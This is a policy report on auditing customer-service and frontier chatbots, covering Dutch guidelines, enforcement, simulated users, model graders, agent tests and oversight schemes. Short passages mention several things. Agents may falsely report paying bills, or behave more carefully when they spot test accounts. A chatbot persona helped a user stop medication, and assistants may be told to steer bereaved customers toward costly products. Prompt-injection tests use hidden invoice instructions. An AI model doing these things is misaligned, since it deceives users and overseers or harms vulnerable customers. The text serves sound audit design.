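The Dutch consumer authority (ACM) and data protection authority (AP) began their work on customer-service chatbots in response to complaints. On 2 October 2025 they said that reports of problems were increasing rapidly, such as wrong or evasive answers and no way to reach an employee. They asked the Commission for design rules to make chatbots honest, recognisable and accessible, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025). Customers who got no help from one chatbot often ended up with another, the news agency AFP reported in Malay Mail (2025).

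The authorities could rely on laws that did not mention chatbots. The law firm Boels Zanders explains in *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* (bz.nl, 2025) that the Dutch Civil Code requires online businesses to offer direct means of contact and to give their contact details before a sale. The firm adds that a business remains fully responsible for what its chatbot tells people. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the EU's highest court has ruled that customers must be able to contact traders directly, quickly and effectively, so a chatbot cannot be the only channel.

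In spring 2026 the two authorities asked companies, researchers and the public for examples of what worked and what did not. The ACM planned to publish a draft in the summer and the final guidelines in the autumn, but the draft came out on 30 November, almost 14 months after the first joint opinion. Anyone can comment on it until 11 January 2027.

Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026) summarises the draft's five principles. An organisation should make clear that the customer is talking to a chatbot, make the chatbot accessible to everyone, give correct information, provide effective contact with an employee when needed, and keep watching for risks. Questions about illness, debt, death or divorce should go straight to a person. A chatbot that has replied a few times that it does not understand the question should transfer the customer. According to Nieuws.nl, the draft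 also advises organisations to keep a notice beside the typing box throughout the conversation.

No one can be fined for ignoring the guidelines themselves, but a company that ignores them may be breaking the laws behind them. The guidelines also give mystery shoppers many of the criteria they need to assess a chatbot. A tester can type nonsense three times and see whether the chatbot offers a person, or mention a dead relative's subscription and count the messages before an employee takes over. A tester can also check in seconds whether a chatbot has a human name, as two-thirds of the Dutch chatbots in one study did, according to Welingelichte Kringen.

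Correct information is harder to test, because someone has to work out the right answers for each organisation. It may also be the most urgent of the five. In a study of Dutch municipalities' chatbots, only one answer in ten was correct. Welingelichte Kringen does not report who ran the study or how many questions it included, so the figure is not a reliable error rate, but it is a reason for the authorities to run a larger test.

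The ACM does not settle individual complaints, but uses them to choose which companies to investigate. This helps it find common annoyances, such as a chatbot that keeps customers from reaching a human. Mystery-shopper tests could also find convincing wrong answers, which customers seldom complain about.

### From a wrong answer to an enforceable order

A complaint about a chatbot can end in an order with a penalty attached. In November 2026 the Belgian data protection authority (Autorité de protection des données) gave a company four months to change how its chatbot app used sensitive information from conversations, such as details about health, to train its AI. If the company misses the deadline, it will owe €1,000 a day for each of two breaches, according to the authority's *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*. Privacy law regulates the use of personal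 data in detail, but no equally detailed law covers wrong answers.

Suppose that an Irish online shop sells lamps to Dutch customers. The Consumentenbond asks the shop's chatbot 50 times whether a customer can return a lamp bought ten days ago, simply because they do not like it. In 20 replies the chatbot says no. EU law gives customers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, so those replies are wrong. An order could then follow like this:

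| Step | Legal basis | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The Consumentenbond reports the test to the ACM with all 50 transcripts | None needed | None |
| The ACM decides to investigate | Regulation 2017/2394, Article 9(6) | None |
| An ACM official buys a lamp under a cover identity and repeats the question | Article 9(3) | None |
| The ACM asks the Irish authority for the shop's chat records and the chatbot's instructions | Article 11 | 30 days, unless they agree otherwise |
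| The ACM shows that the answers broke consumer law | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | None |
| The Irish authority orders the shop to stop, and can fine it | Articles 9(4) and 12 | Six months, with extensions for stated reasons |

The case is most likely to fail when the ACM decides whether to investigate. The authority has limited staff and no duty to take up the complaint, and other companies may have attracted more reports. A good test can make an investigation more likely by showing how often the error occurs and what it costs customers.

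One wrong reply could be enough to prove the breach. In 2015 the EU's highest court considered the case of UPC, a Hungarian cable company that had told one customer the wrong end date for a billing period, so the customer paid for a few days of unwanted service. The court ruled that a false statement to a single customer could be a misleading practice, even if it was unintentional. The shop therefore could not defend itself by pointing to the 30 correct replies.

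If the Consumentenbond had asked ChatGPT the same question, its case would probably fail instead because it could not prove a breach. The directive covers practices directly connected with promoting or selling a product to consumers, and OpenAI does not sell the lamp. A court might decide differently if ChatGPT had also recommended the shop and OpenAI had earned a commission on the sale.

The two time limits add up to about seven months, during which the shop may well replace or correct its chatbot. That would not end the case, because the regulation also applies to breaches that have already stopped. But the original transcripts would then be essential, since nobody could reproduce the wrong answer.

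A customer who has lost money can bring a claim without waiting for an authority to act. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, a passenger. The airline's chatbot had wrongly said that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline had then refused his request for one. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. But the ruling did not require the airline to correct anything for other passengers.

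An order to correct a generative chatbot also has to specify how the authority will check compliance, because the shop cannot prove that the chatbot will never give the wrong answer again. The authority could require 300 repetitions of the question without an error, which would put the error rate for that wording below about 1%. It should also test wordings that the shop has not seen, because otherwise the shop could comply by blocking only the original question.

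## Could such audits be extended to frontier systems?

Watchdogs already test frontier systems when they put questions to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which run on some of the most capable models available. Software can ask a chatbot the same question 300 times, play the customer and mark the answers, so a watchdog could hold thousands of conversations instead of a few hundred. These larger tests of advice are affordable now, provided that people check a sample of the results. Systems that act for the customer, for example by filing a tax return or moving money, are harder to test. Testing them also looks feasible, but it needs help from tax agencies, banks and sometimes the AI companies.

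### Can a model play the customer?

A simulated user is a language model that a tester instructs to play a customer with a given profile and goal. The model writes the first message, then responds to the chatbot's replies until it reaches the goal or a set limit. Unlike a fixed script, it can answer questions the tester did not foresee. *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes a version for banks that bases the simulated customers on real transaction data. Outside testers don't have these records, so they must invent the customers.

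The main problem is that simulated users are easier to help than people:

| Test | What counted as success | With real people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford health trial | Naming a relevant condition | Less than 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Oxford health trial | Choosing the right course of action | Less than 44.2% | 57.3% |
| Airline and shop customer service | The chatbot completing the task | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |

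The health figures come from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the Oxford trial. The researchers repeated the trial with a model in place of each patient. For 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did, whereas real people varied much more. How often simulated patients named the illness in a scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. The trial used models from 2024, so newer simulated patients may do better.

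Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service problems to the same chatbot. People's messages were short 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulated customers tended to give details such as an email address and order number at once, so the chatbot did not have to ask for them. A test that used such customers would therefore miss the fault the FSA found most often in bank advisers, which was failing to ask for the information they needed.

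More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like the real customers, its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The result also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only that model in *Lost in Simulation*, the chatbot's success rate on shop tasks ranged from 67% to 76%. They then gave some of the tasks to people. Americans succeeded 31% of the time on the hardest tasks, where simulated customers had never succeeded, and 39% of the time on tasks where simulated customers had succeeded 60% of the time. These errors are in opposite directions, so they can cancel out in an average.

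The chatbot completed 51% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated users predicted results less accurately for the second group, so a watchdog that relied on them could overlook the customers who get the worst service.

*MirrorBench* (2026), however, cites a study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, although only for mathematics tutoring and writing documents. It may therefore be safer to use simulated users to find the worst of four chatbots than to produce an error rate for publication. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the whole test with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Recruiting those people need not cost much. The Oxford trial paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, less than £3,000 in total,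 though the doctors' and researchers' time would have cost far more.

Automated conversations are also often too short to reveal some faults. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated vulnerable users over ten turns. The psychiatrist character on Character.AI began helping a tester to stop medication only at around message 149. Software could easily hold a conversation that long, but a clinician would still need a long time to read it.

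### Reaching the product that people use

A simulated user also needs access to the product. The test of nine chatbots used a programming interface, which bypasses the public website. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by sending identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways, within seconds of each other, five times each. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on the websites. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Copying the websites' hidden instructions, as far as outsiders know them, did not reliably close the gap.

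In the dispute over Claude's election answers, Anthropic suggested that the programming interface might have made Claude look worse than the public product, but in Wang and colleagues' tests the interface usually made models look better. The comparison is imperfect because they used benchmark questions and either turned off web search or told the chatbot not to use it. Search could matter a great deal for a question about a polling date.

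They published the software that types questions into the websites, so a watchdog need not write its own. They also sent no more than 150 questions every three hours, to stay within the companies' limits. At that pace, 1,500 conversations with one chatbot, each with ten customer messages, would take 300 hours, nearly two weeks of continuous running. A private tester might still break the company's terms of service by automating the website.

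Some products are easier to access for testing. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google over three days in September 2026, using a service that collects search results. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. Where doctors had listed a specific wrong or harmful statement to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained one. The questions came from HealthBench and some were much longer than an ordinary search, so this is not the error rate for typical searches. Still, four researchers at one university tested a product with 2.5 billion monthly users on a larger scale than any consumer organisation has for health advice.

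### Can a model mark the answers?

A model grader is a language model that marks answers against a key. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared a model grader with six clinicians on 90 simulated conversations about mental health, many involving suicide risk. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the grader scored 0.81 with their majority view. This is a good result, but Spring Health, the company that developed the test, employed both the researchers and the clinicians. The clinicians also gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism.

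The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians rated chatbots' behaviour as actively damaging 7% of the time, whereas an earlier version of the grader never used that rating. A grader can therefore match experts' ratings on most answers and still miss the damaging ones.

On HealthBench, AI graders seem to agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another, or slightly less well. Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on 3,000 examples that doctors had marked. Its agreement with the doctors was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the doctors' agreement with one another (0.68). *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, used a smaller set of 52 cases and found agreement of about 0.67 for the graders and 0.73 for the doctors.

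Disagreement among doctors limits how well any grader can perform. In the Japanese study, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items, with a kappa of only 0.51. Where experts disagree about what the answer key means, clarifying the key would help more than improving the grader.

Models are less reliable at judging the customer's experience. GPT-5.1 rated the conversations collected by Zhou and colleagues much higher than the participants did. A watchdog should therefore use a model to check whether the answer gave the right deadline, and ask people whether they understood it. It should also use a second grading model from another company, since a model may give higher scores to answers from the same developer's models.

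### What would 6,000 conversations cost?

The Dutch voter test used 1,500 tester profiles. Running each profile once on four chatbots would produce 6,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, one person would need 1,000 hours to mark them, which would cost £60,000 at £60 an hour. Marking every conversation twice would double the time and the cost.

Software is much cheaper. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tested whether AI agents could act as consumers requesting their own data from data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal information. The agents looked for website designs that obstruct such requests. They completed 81% of the procedures, at an average cost of about $0.52 per broker. If simulating and marking a conversation cost the same as auditing one broker, 6,000 conversations would cost about $3,100.

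A watchdog could then have specialists mark a random 600 conversations, 150 from each chatbot, without seeing the grader's marks. This would take 100 hours and cost £6,000. Suppose the results were:

| | Grader passed the answer | Grader failed the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists judged it good | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Specialists judged it bad | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 360 | 240 | 600 |

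If the grader also passed 60% of all 6,000 answers, publishing that figure would overstate the chatbots' quality. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction:

True share of good answers = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of all answers that the grader passed, q₁ the share of good answers it passed, and q₀ the share of bad answers it failed. In the example, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) gives 50%.

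The 600 hand-marked answers alone give an estimate of 50%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The formula gives a wider margin, about 5.6 points, because it also depends on estimates of the grader's two error rates. The formula is most useful when the hand-marked answers come from another test with a different mix of good and bad answers.

A random sample from the same test allows a better method. Specialists rated as good 75% of the answers that the grader had passed and 12.5% of those it had failed. The watchdog can apply these shares to all the passed and failed answers in the test. This also gives 50%, but narrows the margin of error to about 3.3 points, roughly what marking 900 answers by hand would give. The saving depends heavily on the quality of the grader. If it judged 95% of both good and bad answers correctly, the same 600 hand-marked answers would give as narrow a margin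 as about 2,200 marked without the grader.

The hand-marked sample should include answers from every chatbot, because a grader may score one too high and another too low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main risk of using one correction for several models, and warns that corrections based on few hand-marked answers can be unstable. With 150 hand-marked answers per chatbot, the margin of error for each would be about 6.5 points.

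Agnoli and colleagues used a correction of this kind when they checked whether the pages that Google cited supported its statements. People re-marked 100 statements and disagreed with the software on 19. In 16 of those, they found support where the software had found none, so the uncorrected figure understated the support for Google's statements. After correction, an estimated 56.7% of cited statements had support. The team did not check the medical accuracy marks in the same way, because its members had no clinical training.

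Specialists should also read every answer that the grader flags as dangerous. If they found nothing dangerous among the 360 passed answers in the sample, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be about 30 dangerous answers among the 3,600 that the grader passed.

### Testing a system that acts

An AI agent carries out tasks with software tools, often in many steps. If it gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only 82% of the time. Auditors can also no longer judge the result from a transcript alone, because the agent may report that it has paid a bill when it has not.

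An audit could use the check from the customer-service tasks in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where software compares the shop's or airline's database after the conversation with what it should contain. But customers judged 71% of the runs that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement comes from known mistakes in the benchmark, and some could come from customers who wrongly believe that the agent has done what they asked. An audit should therefore record both the state of the account and what the customer believes has happened.

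| Task | What the auditor needs | Whose help | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| File a tax return | An invented taxpayer with wage and bank records | The tax agency | The return that arrives, and whether the agent asked before sending it |
| Move money | Two accounts the auditor controls, or dummy accounts | The bank, for dummy accounts | Payee, amount, permission and whether the payment can be reversed |
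| Cancel a contract | A dummy customer record | The shop or supplier | Whether the contract has ended, and any fee |
| Remember the user | An account with several weeks of scripted history | The AI company, to see what it has stored | Outdated facts, facts about someone else, and deletion on request |

Some of the test systems needed already exist. The IRS requires tax software companies to send invented returns through a test system before it accepts real ones, and Britain's tax authority gives developers a test service with invented taxpayers. A public auditor could ask to use these, since filing an invented return through the real system could be illegal and would leave false records. Payments are easier to test because an auditor can send £5 between two of its own accounts without anyone's help.

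A model may recognise that an account contains dummy records and behave more carefully than usual, so the names, transactions and correspondence need to look ordinary. A company that helps to set up the accounts also knows that a test is coming, so the auditor could arrange access for a whole year and keep the dates and tasks secret.

Testers also need to check whether agents stay within their instructions. Mills recommended that the FCA lead work on a framework for financial agents in which customers give instructions with a defined scope and limits, and can withdraw them. A tester can set a £100 limit and ask for something that costs £110, or withdraw permission halfway through a task and see whether the agent stops. Testers can also try what security researchers call prompt injection, for example by giving the agent an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay someone else.

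### Personal answers and changing models

A chatbot that remembers its users may give each of them a different answer to the same question. Testers can script account histories to study this, but the scripts cover only the kinds of user the testers think of. A watchdog could instead recruit volunteers to ask ten set questions from their own accounts and send in the answers. With 200 volunteers, it would get 2,000 answers and could check whether older or poorer users received worse ones. The volunteers would have to remove private details before sending the answers, because a personalised answer can reveal an illness or a debt.

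A model may change between the test and the report, so testers can repeat part of the test just before publication. Suppose 30% of answers contained an error in March. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10% by September, testers would need about 60 independent answers in both months. The report could then give both error rates and their dates. With automation, testers could practically repeat the questions every month and also see whether a fault returned after an update.

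### Which risks can a customer find?

Customer-style tests suit faults that appear in ordinary conversations, most clearly wrong advice and poor handling of a crisis, but also manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) deals with companies that instruct their own assistants to exploit vulnerable customers. Its method assumes an outsider who sees only the replies. Because a single conversation may look like friendly service, a tester could present the assistant with two customers who differ only in that one has just been bereaved, repeat this many times, and see whether the bereaved customer is steered towards the expensive product more often.

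These tests do not suit dangerous biological or cyber abilities, since a refusal does not show what the model could do without its safeguards. Mystery shoppers also cannot find very rare failures. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure that occurs once in a million conversations takes about three million conversations without a failure. At $0.52 each, they would cost about $1.6 million. The company running the chatbot can instead search the records of its real conversations.

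Mystery shoppers also cannot see what a model does inside the company that built it, where it may write software or run experiments. An auditor needs the company's records and access to its staff to examine that work.

### Who could examine the rest?

| Scheme | What it covers | Can it compel the developer? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | No, it relies on agreement | Tests new models, including GPT-6 Astra |
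| EU AI Office, under Article 92 of the AI Act | Legal duties of general-purpose models, and systemic risks | Yes | In force since August 2026, with no published evaluation known |
| Illinois audits | Whether large developers meet the law's safety framework requirements | Yes | Start in January 2028 |
| US pre-release access | Advanced models, chiefly their cybersecurity risks | Officially no | Terms not public |

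Government AI institutes have the technical skill to test models for dangerous abilities, and sometimes get access to them before release. The UK institute depends on developers' cooperation, so a company could withhold the access needed for the test that would embarrass it most.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, or if it cannot tell from the documents it has requested whether the company is complying with the Act. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can face a large fine. The EU's code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A consumer organisation's evidence of manipulation could therefore be relevant, but evidence that a chatbot quoted an outdated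 savings limit would not be.

Illinois will require independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the law covers companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each company must hire an auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such audits.

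The Illinois audits will not check ordinary advice. The law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks, or loss of control. Bad tax advice that cost ten million people $200 each would cause $2 billion in damage but still not qualify. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the audits also test a company against its own published framework. A company that makes modest promises may therefore find them easier to keep. However, the law does require large developers to regularly send the state's emergency agency a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

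The federal scheme is harder to assess. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) explains that the order targets cybersecurity risks. The order rules out mandatory licensing but sets up a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*.

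Cooperation may not be voluntary in practice. Lawfare reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Consumer organisations can learn little from the framework while its terms are secret.

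### Should there be a standing programme?

The laws and institutes above don't bring together experts on AI and experts on advice. A government institute can run 6,000 conversations but may need an ombudsman, who sees the complaints, to tell it which pension mistake costs people the most. The ombudsman, in turn, may have nobody who can correct a model grader's errors. In a standing public programme, watchdogs could choose the subjects and write the answer keys, the institute could run the conversations, and regulators could decide whether to act on the results.

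A programme that tested four chatbots on tax, money, health and consumer rights every three months might cost:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 15 people at £90,000, including overheads | £1,350,000 |
| Answer keys | 800 questions at 90 minutes, £60 an hour | £72,000 |
| Marking by hand | 16 tests, 600 conversations each at ten minutes | £96,000 |
| Simulated users and graders | 96,000 conversations at $0.52 | £40,000 |
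| Trials with real people | Four at £40,000 | £160,000 |
| Test accounts, legal advice and security | | £150,000 |
| Total | | £1,868,000 |

The staff might include six subject specialists on loan from watchdogs, five engineers and statisticians, two lawyers, and two people to manage the programme and publish results. These are rough guesses, and tests of agents could cost much more. Nearly three-quarters of the money goes on permanent staff, so it makes more sense for watchdogs to share them than for each to hire its own.

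A permanent team could also maintain test accounts, repeat questions after each update and negotiate access once for several watchdogs. Its results would be easier to compare from year to year than those of occasional tests by different organisations.

The programme faces serious objections. It would need a steady supply of secret questions, since companies could train their products on published ones. Companies could also advertise a good score as if it were a safety certificate. A single official ranking might discourage consumer organisations from running their own tests, which have often found faults before public bodies looked for them.

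The programme could also become too close to the companies it tests. It would need their cooperation for some tests of agents, and its engineers might hope to work for them later. It should take no money from them and give them no veto over publication. Staff who leave should have to wait before joining a company they have tested. The Illinois ban on financial interests between auditor and developer is a useful model, though Illinois still lets the developer choose the auditor.

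Governments can misuse such a programme too. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, warns that officials who vet models before release could extract concessions from companies and restrict speech. The danger is smaller if the programme tests products after release and cannot block them. Even so, testing chatbots' advice on whether to vote for the government should stay with independent bodies. The government's own chatbots also need an outside tester, preferably a public auditor who reports to the legislature.

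On balance, there is a good case for a pilot because shared tools would help every watchdog even if the programme never published a ranking. It could begin with money advice, where mistakes are common and the FCA and Which? already know much of the subject. Tests of agents could follow once banks agree to provide accounts.

### Has any government started one?

No government is known to have started a standing programme that tests public chatbots as customers use them. The closest proposal comes from Mills, who suggested that the FCA assess AI models itself. The regulator's AI Lab would do this work and publish practical lessons. Mills also wanted the FCA to have a relationship with the AI Security Institute, so that the FCA would learn early about new AI abilities that could affect finance.

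The FCA could test agents using some of the equipment from AI Live Testing and its "Supercharged Sandbox", which the chip maker Nvidia supports, but firms join both schemes voluntarily. It is unclear whether the proposed testing capability is among the six recommendations that the FCA is taking up. Even if it is, Mills wanted it to stay small and avoid building large infrastructure, and it would cover only financial services.
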